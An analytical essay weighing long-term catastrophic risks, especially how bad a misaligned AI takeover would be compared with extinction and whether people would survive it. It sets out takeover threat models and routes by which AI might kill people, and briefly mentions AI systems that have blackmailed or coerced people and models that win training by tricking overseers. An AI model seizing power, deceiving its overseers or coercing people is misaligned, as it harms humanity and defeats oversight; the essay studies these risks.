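In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes compared to artificial general intelligence safety* (2022), Denkenberger and three co-authors tried to compare a recoverable catastrophe with AI by estimating how much each dollar spent on resilient foods or AI safety would improve humanity's long-term future. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, can be grown with little sunlight. The benefit of spending on them depends on the chance of a disaster that ruins harvests, the share of the future's value it would destroy, and how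 much of that loss preparation would prevent. The benefit of spending on AI safety depends on the risk of an AI catastrophe and how much the spending would lower it.

The model used a range for each input instead of a single value, and a computer drew from those ranges many times. One version took some inputs from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes, and another used one author's judgements. In both, the next dollar spent on food did more good than a dollar spent on AI safety in about 99% of draws. For the hundred-millionth dollar, the figures were about 86% with the survey and 95% with the author's inputs.

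Those percentages measure how often food comes out ahead given the assumed ranges, not how likely the ranges are to be right. Denkenberger and his colleagues warn that uncertainty about the model greatly reduces confidence in the result. Denkenberger's group works on such foods, and he and his colleagues chose their inputs for AI before the rapid advances of the following years. The share of the future lost in a famine is essentially *L*, and estimates of *L* by users of Arepo's calculator differed by a factor of almost 50.

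Denkenberger has since explained why he prefers to estimate that share directly. He had earlier modelled recovery from collapse, but he came to think that this missed the danger of global totalitarianism and of worse values in AI.

Shulman draws a different conclusion from the same indirect effects. He would judge measures that protect neutral developing countries from nuclear winter mainly by the lives they save now. He thinks concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, on biological risks. Denkenberger replies that food plans could also keep the world economy working. Governments that knew how to feed their people without sunlight would have less reason to ban exports, so trade might continue and industrial civilisation might never collapse.

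## Whether other intelligent life would replace an extinct humanity

The value scale puts extinction without a successor at 0, whatever happens afterwards. If nothing of value would follow, the distance from 0 to 1 represents the entire value of humanity's expected future. But another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle the galaxies that people would have reached. Extinction would then destroy less value than it seems to, and a catastrophe that also blocked those successors could be worse than extinction.

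The replaced share, *R*, is the value that other intelligent life would create only because humanity was gone, divided by the value of humanity's expected future. The net loss from extinction is then 1 − *R* times the value of that future.

### A second intelligent species on Earth

Vasco Grilo, a writer on the EA Forum, thinks a successor species would almost certainly evolve. The last mass extinction happened 66 million years ago, and he takes that as the average time evolution needs to produce a species like ours if no similar disaster interrupts it. He assumes that such disasters also come every 66 million years on average. Evolution then has an even chance of finishing before the next one, so he doubles the average wait to 132 million years. He also assumes that the wait follows an exponential distribution, which means that success is equally likely in every year:

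chance of no successor = e^(−habitable years left ÷ average wait)

With 1 billion habitable years left, that is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

Grilo's doubling doesn't follow from his assumptions. If success is equally likely in every year, a disaster wipes out no progress, and the average wait stays at 66 million years. That mistake makes his estimate more cautious, but the choice of starting point matters much more. Grilo gets a chance of about 1 in 10⁷⁹ that no successor evolves by using the roughly 5.5 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. He accepts that the true chance is higher because the model may be wrong.

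Arepo, who built the collapse calculators, replied that the climate would become too hostile for intelligent life in perhaps 100 to 500 million years, long before the oceans evaporated. The table gives the chance that no successor evolves.

| Average wait | 1 billion habitable years left | 500 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 million years | 0.05% | 2% | 47% |
| 1 billion years | 37% | 61% | 90% |
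| 10 billion years | 90% | 95% | 99% |

We can't easily estimate the average wait for intelligence to evolve from Earth's history, because we live on a planet where it did evolve. If the true average were 10 billion years, only about 0.7% of planets like Earth would produce a civilisation within 66 million years of a mass extinction. The inhabitants of those few planets could still conclude from their own history that intelligence evolves quickly.

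In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model of this problem based on **hard steps**, which are steps in evolution that would usually take much longer than the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains that on planets that complete every hard step in time, each step takes about equally long on average, however improbable it was. We therefore can't infer from the time a step took on Earth whether it would normally take ten billion years or a trillion.

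The same model offers Grilo some support. If there were six hard steps in Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years, each would take nearly 800 million years on average, and a given step would finish within 66 million years only about 7% of the time. That suggests the last stage wasn't a hard step, although the process that led to human intelligence may have started long before the asteroid struck.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, humans appeared when they did because Earth's surface only gradually became habitable for each new kind of life, and human-like life may be a probable outcome. If so, a successor could evolve fairly soon, provided whatever killed humanity left Earth's surface habitable for such life.

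Arepo thinks advanced intelligence may have been an accident. Abstract reasoning did little to help foragers survive, and according to one theory it spread because it attracted mates, which might never happen again. Even a small chance that this is right makes it much more likely that no successor would evolve. Someone who gives 90% probability to Grilo's average wait and 10% to an average of 10 billion years should put the chance of no successor at about 9%, nearly 180 times Grilo's estimate.

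### What a successor species could achieve

A new species would start later than humanity, and the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. With probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light, a civilisation that set out 10 billion years from now could reach only about 15% of the volume available to one setting out today. At a steady rate, that is a loss of about 17% per billion years, but only 2.5% over 132 million years. Delay would therefore greatly reduce the reachable volume only if it were long, and in that case a successor probably wouldn't evolve before Earth became uninhabitable.

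Depleted resources could matter more. Arepo points out that fossil fuels formed over the whole history of complex life, so tens of millions of years would restore only a fraction of them. Uranium would never return, and the phosphorus that farming has washed into the sea would stay thinly scattered over the seabed. If these shortages kept a later species from leaving Earth, it would replace very little of a future in which humanity might have reached other galaxies.

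*R* also depends on what the new species would value. Arepo argues that if humanity's present values are good partly by luck, another species is unlikely to share them, while Grilo sees no reason to expect an equally capable species to have worse values than ours. Grilo's view is reasonable for someone who cares about happiness, whoever has it, but *R* should be lower for someone who cares about friendship, music or justice as humans understand them. If a successor were 91% likely to appear but would create half as much value as humanity, *R* would be about 0.45.

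The new species might also destroy itself, but this lowers *R* only if it would be more likely to do so than we are, because humanity's expected future already includes that danger.

The chance that another intelligent species would replace humanity also depends on the cause of extinction. A virus that killed only humans would leave apes, elephants and crows, while a large enough asteroid might kill every land animal heavier than 25 kilograms. Suppose a successor had a 90% chance of evolving after the virus and a 30% chance after the asteroid, and would create as much value as humanity would have. The asteroid would then destroy seven times as much of the future's expected value as the virus (70% against 10%).

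### Aliens as replacements

Hanson and colleagues used their model to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If intelligent life requires *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them grows with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many stars will shine far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future. They calculate that over 99% would arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

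One suggestion is that civilisations have a deadline for appearing. Some civilisations, called "grabby", expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared early.

The model has three inputs:

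- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** Hanson and his co-authors treat the present date on Earth as a typical starting date for one.
- **How fast they expand.** Slow civilisations would appear as large altered regions in the sky, and astronomers see none. Fast ones would arrive soon after their light did, leaving little time in which to see them coming.
- **How many hard steps there are.** From the timing of events on Earth, they take six as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

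"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" concludes that grabby civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the regions they control, already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity died out, its neighbours would probably take many of the galaxies it would have settled.

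The evidence for this is indirect. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that expansion would be visible, arguing that an empty-looking sky doesn't rule out machines spreading quietly. If Mills and his co-authors are right that there were no hard steps, the model's power law also loses its basis.

A deeper problem is how to reason from the fact that we exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* tests several rules for doing so. Under the self-indication assumption, theories are more likely if more observers like us exist on them, which makes it almost certain that many grabby civilisations are within humanity's eventual reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. If those observers are the members of civilisations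 like ours, this rule gives about an 85% chance that there are no grabby civilisations within reach. This contradicts Hanson's result, although he and his co-authors implicitly relied on the same rule. The answer reverses again if planets around long-lived stars can definitely support advanced life.

### From alien numbers to a replaced share

In a series of forum posts from 2025, Maxime Riché uses such models to estimate how much of humanity's future would be replaced by aliens. The final post, *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, estimates that other civilisations would eventually use 84% of the resources that humanity would have used, and would create 90% as much value with them. Multiplying these gives an *R* of about 0.75, so preventing human extinction would be worth only about a quarter as much as it otherwise would be.

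The 84% relies on evidential decision theory, in which people treat their own choice as evidence of what exact copies of them elsewhere in the universe will choose. Possible worlds with many civilisations contain more of those copies, so they count for more in the decision, which means the 84% isn't an ordinary probability. Riché's more cautious estimate on the same basis is 64%. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, the figure is at most 50%, or at most 1% with the more cautious model.

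The 90% estimate has less support. Riché calls it a speculative guess and defends it by saying that we know too little about any civilisation's long-term value to expect humanity to be unusual. That is a reason not to assume that aliens would do worse than humanity, but it is not evidence that they would do well. Together, the two inputs allow *R* to be anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.75, depending largely on unresolved questions about how to reason and decide.

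Greaves deliberately leaves aliens out when she considers defining existential catastrophe as extinction. The loss of Earth's intelligent life would count as one even if an unrelated civilisation survived elsewhere. She argues that the absolute amount of value lost matters, not the proportion of the cosmos's total value, and happy aliens in a distant galaxy would not reduce that amount.

This is convincing for aliens who would live the same lives whether or not humanity survived. But aliens who moved into galaxies that humans would otherwise have occupied would reduce the absolute loss as well, so their contribution belongs in *R*.

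### How an AI takeover could prevent replacement

A pandemic that killed every human would leave other animals free to evolve and distant aliens free to expand. A misaligned AI that kept running could stop both. Even if it weren't hostile to other life, it could prevent any new species from building a civilisation here by using Earth's land and sunlight for its own purposes. If it spread through space, it would occupy galaxies that aliens would have reached later. Grilo draws the same contrast, arguing that control over the future would probably be lost permanently if AI caused human extinction.

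To compare the two outcomes, let *a* be the value of the future under AI control as a share of humanity's expected future, before adjusting for replacement. The takeover value *m* is measured from what extinction would leave, so:

*m* = (*a* − *R*) ÷ (1 − *R*)

badness of takeover ÷ badness of extinction = (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *R*)

| Replaced share *R* | *m* if *a* = 0 | Takeover compared with extinction | *m* if *a* = 0.3 | Takeover compared with extinction |
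|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Equally bad | 0.3 | 0.7 times as bad |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times as bad | −0.4 | 1.4 times as bad |
| 0.75 | −3 | 4 times as bad | −1.8 | 2.8 times as bad |
| 0.95 | −19 | 20 times as bad | −13 | 14 times as bad |

So *m* can be far below 0 even if the AI-controlled future contains no suffering. It is negative whenever the AI systems would create less value than the successors they shut out. If we use Grilo's 0.05% chance that no successor evolves and assume a successor would be as good as humanity, a takeover that left nothing of value would be nearly 2,000 times as bad as extinction. Grilo doesn't assume that a future run by AI would be worthless.

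The comparison applies only to AI systems that survive and expand. Riché argues that many might not, because destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and then surviving without it. Developers may also train AI systems not to value their own survival. In the numerical examples in the final post, Riché assumes that half of misaligned systems never settle space. If such a system killed everyone and then broke down, other life could still take humanity's place.

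For this reason, Riché sees value in what some call "Plan B" work, which aims to stop a misaligned AI from spreading into space if alignment fails. In Riché's model, an aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. In the more optimistic example, half of AI systems are aligned. Without alien replacement, raising the chance that humanity settles space by one percentage point is worth 0.67 points, and preventing one point of misaligned expansion is worth nothing. With *R* at 0.75, the value of raising the chance of settlement falls to 0.17 and the value of preventing misaligned expansion rises to 0.5. These figures don't account for how hard each would be to achieve.

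Replacement therefore weakens the case for accepting AI risk to prevent other extinctions. If *R* is 0.75 and the future after an AI takeover would be worthless, removing a 3% risk of a pandemic that killed everyone would justify adding less than 0.75 percentage points of takeover risk, compared with 3 points if nobody would replace humanity.

The effect of *R* on *L* depends on the kind of damage a recoverable catastrophe does. If a war's only lasting effect were a 10% chance that the survivors eventually died out, *L* would be 0.10 regardless of *R*, because others could replace them just as they could replace us. But if the survivors' descendants settled space and permanently created 10% less value, they would occupy the same galaxies we would have, so nobody else would make up the difference. With *R* at 0.75, *L* would be 0.4, and extinction would be only 2.5 times as bad as the war.

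## Whether people would survive an AI takeover

Since a takeover need not kill anyone, loss of control and death could combine in several ways:

- Everyone dies, either during the takeover or in the years after it.
- Many people die while AI systems seize power, and the rest live on under their control.
- Most people survive, but with no say over the future and only the resources that AI systems leave them.
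- People have no power but live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if a superintelligence decided to keep humanity, it could do so as perfectly as the resources it set aside allowed.

AI systems might also keep survivors in misery, which could make the future a suffering-dominated one.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance that everyone died, and that about 50% of people alive at the time would die in expectation. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

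His definitions affect the numbers. He defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power, which excludes cases where people sell their power in deals that the AI systems mostly honour. He counts people as dead if they are made extremely different without their consent. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

### Three routes to death

AI systems might kill people to take control. A system only slightly more capable than humanity would be vulnerable to missile strikes, sabotage or a rival AI, and a pandemic would kill most of the people who could organise them. Failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could also kill many people.

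Greenblatt expects this route to kill about 25% of people on average, partly because human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's population. An AI system that was steadily gaining power might also avoid provoking resistance. Commenters on the forum version of the notes objected that coup leaders spare people because they want a population to rule and fear foreign sanctions, and that neither motive would restrain an AI system.

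One commenter thought starting a nuclear war might be the easiest way for an AI to take over. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than 25% of people. That is far below the roughly 80% that Xia and colleagues found for their largest war, so his estimate may be too low for takeovers that begin this way.

The second route is industrial expansion. After taking over, AI systems might build so much industry that they boil the oceans or consume the biosphere, even if they aren't hostile to people. Greenblatt thinks that if they had full power and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die.

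AI systems might also aim to harm or alter people. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so a system could end up with goals about them, such as rewiring every human brain to approve of the system. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because a system that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific ones.

| Route | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Killing as part of the takeover | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die in expectation |
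| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| Active wish to harm or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

If these risks are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.96), or 22%, close to Greenblatt's rounded total of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds 26 percentage points to the 25% from extinction, bringing expected deaths to about half of humanity.

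In a later comment, he raised his estimates for industrial expansion to a 35% chance that most people die and a 25% chance of something like extinction. If his other figures stay the same, the total chance of extinction rises to about 32%.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than let industry kill them. If he is right, an average death toll of 50% describes an outcome that would rarely happen.

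### The small cost of sparing people

Greenblatt's main reason for expecting survivors is that AI systems would give up very little by keeping people alive. The systems could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while they moved people inside. He thinks this would delay their expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

About 17% of the reachable galaxies slip out of reach every billion years, as noted earlier, so waiting a year would lose about one five-billionth of the reachable volume. This agrees with Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth of all the resources the AI systems could eventually use. Leaving Earth habitable would take more resources than building shelters, but probably still less than a billionth of the total. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might take only a trillionth,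 though many people would regard that as death.

An AI system might spare humanity even if it cared about people only slightly. In this debate, "caring" means being willing to give up resources for people, whether or not the system feels anything. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these estimates imply a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that AI systems would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

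He gives several reasons why a small motive might fail. Impatient AI systems might care a great deal about avoiding even a month's delay. Competing systems might be in an industrial race where any that paused would lose a large share of the resources. Or a system might never get around to such a minor goal, as often happens in human organisations. He then lowers his estimate of the risk a little, mainly because he sees perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is much stronger, enough for the AI systems to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it.

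An AI system that took over might spare people because of its own preferences or for the sake of trade. Aliens it met later might reward it for having kept humans alive. Some philosophers and AI researchers also take seriously **acausal trade**, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other will do. For example, a civilisation elsewhere that had aligned its AI might devote some resources to the goals of misaligned systems that it predicted would spare their makers.

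Greenblatt attributes roughly 60% of his hope to trade and 40% to the AI system's own preferences. The trade argument is fragile because it depends on who else exists and what they want. In the models discussed earlier, the chance that any expanding alien civilisation is within reach ranges from about 15% to near certainty. Some trading partners might also prefer stored copies of people to living people.

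Another commenter put the chance that AI systems would care even a little, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% lowers the chance of a sufficient small motive from 68% to 12%, and most takeovers would then end with industry killing nearly everyone.

### The case that nobody would survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says the prediction applies to AI built with anything like modern methods and our present understanding of AI.

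Soares's earlier essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives reasons a completely indifferent superintelligence would kill people. Plants and animals contain energy it could use, and enclosing the Sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another that threatened the first, so it would be safer to remove them. Humans might be useful for a while, but machines could replace them as cars replaced most working horses. People keep most of the remaining horses because they like them, and an indifferent superintelligence would not have that reason to keep humans.

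The usual reply is that space is so large that a superintelligence could easily leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

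Readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times that amount. One also argued that people would be asking to keep what they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. But Yudkowsky's narrower point is that someone with no interest in a goal won't spend even a tiny share of their wealth on it, so the size of the Solar System wouldn't protect people from an AI system that doesn't care about them.

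This defeats the argument from size alone, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt, who expects some caring or some payment. In a follow-up interview with the *Bankless* podcast, Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny amount of caring would be enough. But he thinks creating it is "basically the same problem" as making an AI system care completely, just as a computer that ran Windows 11 only occasionally would still need all of Windows 11.

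*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book, gives a fuller version of this argument. Suppose an AI system spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Its other preferences might also lead it to edit the people it kept, as human conservationists might remove the most painful parasites from nature. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, but they mainly expect that AI systems wouldn't care about people at all.

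### Whether slight kindness is rare

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known reply in an exchange with Soares that *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* reproduces. He argues that humans, the only intelligent species we can observe, spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures, although evolution did not specifically select for this. He thinks it would therefore be strange to feel sure that AI systems would be a million times less kind, especially since developers train them to imitate people and reward them for seeming considerate.

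Soares doubts that humans are kind in the relevant way. He thinks people who met a young alien civilisation would be tempted to teach it friendship rather than give it what it wanted. Christiano answers that most people would try to help differently if they saw that their help horrified someone, and that respecting a creature's wishes doesn't require a perfect theory of what it wants.

Oliver Habryka, who also took part, expects kindness towards existing people to break down as a mind becomes more powerful and reconsiders its concepts. For example, an AI system might decide that some idealised human-like being deserved its concern more than actual humans did. Christiano also gives some weight to the fact that developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent, whereas evolution mostly shaped humans before they were clever enough to replace kind habits with calculation. He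 thinks the continued training would remove kindness only if being kind made an AI system do worse in training.

Greenblatt and one of Greenblatt's critics also disagree about what slight caring means. The critic compares it to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI system that slightly valued Earth might likewise always prefer another galaxy. Greenblatt replies that caring can also limit what someone will do to others. Few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, however much they could do with it.

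Christiano's example makes it unreasonable to be nearly certain of extinction, but one species is too little evidence to show how common kindness is among minds produced in other ways. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Soares moved slightly towards him during the exchange, giving more weight to the possibility that AI systems would keep people and "warp them" rather than kill them. That shift would hardly change Greenblatt's estimate, since Greenblatt already counts drastic changes without consent as deaths.

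### Evidence from current AI systems

Current AI models usually behave considerately towards people, which might support Greenblatt and Christiano. But The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, notes that AI systems have already tried to blackmail, threaten or coerce people.

Neither kind of behaviour is much evidence of whether people would survive a takeover. Developers reward models for acting considerately, so a model would learn to do so whether or not it would still spare people once it had all the power. Suppose a model that truly cared would pass a set of safety tests 95% of the time, and one that had only learned to appear caring would pass 90% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the tests should put the chance that the model truly cares at only 51% after it passes.

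Blackmail by a model shows that it may harm people when doing so serves its goal. This is some evidence about whether AI systems would kill people as part of a takeover, but we can infer little from it about whether they would use a billionth of their resources to keep people alive when nobody could threaten them, a choice no existing system has faced.

Survival would also depend on how the AI systems that took over behaved, rather than on how most systems behave. If training made most models kind, the ones that seized power would probably be those in which it had failed. Good behaviour by the average model could therefore be evidence that a takeover is less likely, but not that people would be more likely to survive one.

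*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Yudkowsky and Soares, whose prediction is indeed hard to test. If good behaviour by weaker systems doesn't count against the prediction, little except a takeover could refute it. But Greenblatt's 25% estimate is just as hard to test.

### Expected deaths and long-term potential

With 8 billion people alive, a takeover would cause 4 billion expected deaths on Greenblatt's estimate and 8 billion on Yudkowsky and Soares's. A very bad nuclear war, with 5 billion deaths, falls between the two. A policy that added one percentage point to the risk of takeover and removed one point from the risk of such a war would therefore save 10 million lives in expectation if Greenblatt is right, but cause 30 million more deaths if Yudkowsky and Soares are.

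Whether people survive may make little difference to long-term potential. If AI systems left people a billionth of the reachable resources, and people used them as well as humanity would have used the whole, the survivors would add only a billionth to the takeover value, *m*. A thousandth of the resources would add 0.001. In either case, nearly all of *m* would depend on what the AI systems did with the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares say confining humanity to a "terrarium" would still be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and Greenblatt also expects the future to be much less good even if people survive.

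This assumes that humanity would otherwise have spread through space. Survivors could matter far more if people would otherwise have stayed on Earth and lasted only five more centuries. If AI systems protected a population of today's size for 1,000 centuries, those lives alone would make *m* 200, or 20 if life without power were worth only a tenth as much.

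## What a future controlled by misaligned AI might be worth

If humanity would otherwise have spread through space, the takeover value, *m*, depends almost entirely on what AI systems would do with the resources they had seized. Published guesses run from about 0 to about 1, and most of the disagreement comes down to three questions:

- Would the AI systems, or anything they made, be conscious?
- If so, would those lives go well?
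- Would the systems want anything that people have reason to want, such as knowledge, friendship or the happiness of others?

In a 2018 post on which AI systems would make good successors to humanity, Paul Christiano distinguishes between being a **moral patient**, whose suffering or happiness matters in itself, and having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. Something can have either property without the other. A contented sadist is a moral patient with bad preferences, and a machine without feelings that filled planets with happy creatures would have good preferences but no welfare of its own. Christiano thinks preferences matter more in the long run, presumably because they determine what a civilisation builds.

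### Why *m* might be close to 0

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the classic argument that human values have many parts and that leaving out a single one could lose nearly everything. His best-known example is boredom. AI systems that shared every human value except the wish for novelty might work out the best possible experience and then repeat it across the universe forever. Systems that valued everything except consciousness might build laboratories, cities and works of art across the universe with nobody there to enjoy them, as in Bostrom's image of a Disneyland with no children.

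The argument works best if value is a product of many factors, an idea that MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also explore in the *Better Futures* essays. Suppose a future scores 100% on nine factors and 1% on a tenth. It is worth 1% of the best possible future if the factors multiply, but about 90% if they are added with equal weights.

The claim that values multiply, so that losing one makes the future nearly worthless, is plausible for consciousness, because on many moral views nothing matters to anyone in a world without experience. It is less plausible for other values, since few people would call a civilisation without music or jokes nearly worthless, even if it would be poorer. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the assumption that AI systems would pursue the values they did have to such an extreme that nothing of the missing ones remained.

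People who expect a future controlled by misaligned AI to contain no consciousness often think of intelligence as optimisation. On this view, humans became powerful because they are good at reaching goals, while joy, curiosity and friendship are among the goals they have. A machine could then be much better at reaching goals without having any inner life.

Christiano doesn't go that far, but he rejects the comforting comparison between AI systems and children. He thinks it is just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He also doubts that much value would appear by accident. If an AI system had the goal of making some object, and those objects happened to have good experiences, the total value would still be small because nobody was trying to increase it.

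### Barnett's case for not preferring human control

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argues that someone who accepts the total view has no default reason to prefer a future under human control. AI systems that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that did so would leave an empty planet. The total view counts wellbeing equally whoever has it, so anyone claiming that the takeover would destroy most of the future's value would have to show that the AI civilisation would contain much less wellbeing than ours. Barnett considers two arguments for this and finds both weak.

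One argument is that AI systems that escape human control are less likely to be conscious. Barnett replies that consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Leading theories also describe consciousness as a kind of information processing, which machines could perform too. And if complex minds tend to be conscious, that should hold whether or not they obey people.

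Beings with strange goals could still live good lives. Barnett imagines a society of conscious beings who love making paperclips and feel satisfied when they make more. He sees little moral difference between wanting a paperclip and wanting a luxury watch. He also doubts that AI systems would have such alien goals, because developers train them on huge amounts of human writing.

The other argument is that people would deliberately fill the universe with happy beings and AI systems would not. Barnett thinks this is too generous to people. Few people are utilitarians, and most of the animals people breed are raised for meat. People also like to leave nature alone, which would stop them from converting land into data centres that might support vast numbers of conscious minds. He expects the owners of humanity's future resources to spend most of them on their own consumption. The number of conscious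 beings would then depend on whether conscious workers could produce goods more cheaply than unconscious ones, and that should be much the same whether people or AI systems were in control.

He therefore considers the value of aligning AI unclear and plausibly close to neutral on the total view, though not on views that give special weight to people alive now. That corresponds to an *m* of around 1, with wide uncertainty. In a later essay, he says it is best to suspend judgement when there is so little evidence.

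A net-risk calculation needs a number for *m*, and not knowing whether an AI civilisation would be more or less valuable than a human one doesn't automatically make that number 1. If an AI civilisation were equally likely to be ten times as valuable as a human one or a tenth as valuable, *m* would be 5.05. If it were equally likely to be just as valuable or worth nothing, *m* would be 0.5.

Barnett's evidence on consciousness is better than his evidence on whether the AIs' lives would go well. One commenter pointed out that AI systems would probably spend far more time producing than consuming, so the quality of their working lives would matter most. Pain may be a crude motivator that intelligent systems don't need, but fear and stress might still be useful to them.

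### Greenblatt's replies

In a debate with Barnett on the EA Forum, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that AI systems that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value that people would achieve if they stayed in control. If nothing of value would follow extinction, his guess corresponds to an *m* of 0.1 to 0.3.

His reason isn't loyalty to the human species. He would expect 50–90% of the value if aliens took over instead, and would be fairly happy to hand the universe to dogs carefully made as intelligent as people. In his ideal future, only a tiny fraction of resources would support biological humans. The rest would go to beings that have much better experiences or need far fewer resources to run.

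The two men disagree about where most of the value would come from. Greenblatt thinks people who reflected carefully for a long time would become more altruistic and spend some of their resources on creating as much value as they could. He expects this spending to produce more value than the workers who happen to exist in an economy.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a unit of resources creates 1 unit of value when a civilisation spends it on ordinary consumption, and *k* units when a civilisation spends it on doing as much good as possible. If people spend a share *h* of their resources in the second way and AI systems spend a share *a*, then:

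*m* = (1 − *a* + *ak*) ÷ (1 − *h* + *hk*)

| Value of deliberate spending, *k* | *m* if people spend 5% and AI 0% | *m* if people spend 5% and AI 1% | *m* if people spend 0.1% and AI 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

If deliberate spending does only ten times as much good as ordinary consumption, Barnett is roughly right even when AI systems have no altruism. If it does a thousand times as much, a few people with good values could account for nearly all the value of a human-controlled future, and losing them would be a disaster. The table assumes that ordinary consumption supports equally good lives in both civilisations. If the AI systems weren't conscious and never spent anything deliberately, *m* would be 0 in every row.

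Barnett later said that his argument didn't depend on workers being the main source of value. More broadly, he saw little difference between human and AI consumption from a utilitarian standpoint.

They also disagree about what a takeover would reveal. Greenblatt defines it as an illegal seizure of power by AI systems acting on their own. Since developers would have been trying to prevent a takeover, he treats one as strong evidence that they failed to give the systems good motives. He describes a scenario, somewhat worse than the one he expects, in which developers train a model on the equivalent of 100 million years of low-quality web text and then repeatedly select versions that get results. Some of those versions would succeed by tricking their overseers and pursuing reward ruthlessly.

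Barnett answers that evolution, culture and ordinary life also reward deception. He says that people asked what they would do as world dictator, for example, might not describe what they would actually do. He also says that people are ruthless about survival and status, and that aliens might be too. He therefore finds it odd to trust aliens more than AI systems that learned from human writing and whose makers tried to align them. He thinks "takeover" is too vague to be good evidence, and asks whether Europe took over the world in the age of imperialism.

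His comparison with aliens is fair, and Greenblatt's large gap between aliens and AI rests mainly on intuition. But despite his reply about deception, the systems that seized power would probably be worse than average.

Greenblatt also argues that people who stayed in control could use AI to do an enormous amount of research and philosophy before deciding what to do with the universe. If they concluded that some kind of AI would make better use of it, they could still hand it over. Barnett objects that this preserves options only for those who already trust human values. The value of waiting does depend on people making reasonable choices later, but not on their present values being good.

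When Greenblatt asked for numbers, Barnett gave these, warning that he hadn't thought about them much:

| Kind of AI | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned | 15% | 25% |

Dividing the unaligned value by the aligned value gives 0.15 for AI built tomorrow and 0.5 for AI built in a century. Barnett included his special concern for people alive now and for present communities and values, so these ratios aren't estimates of *m* on the total view. But they do show that someone can defend AI civilisations in theory and still expect to lose most of what he cares about if unaligned AI arrives soon.

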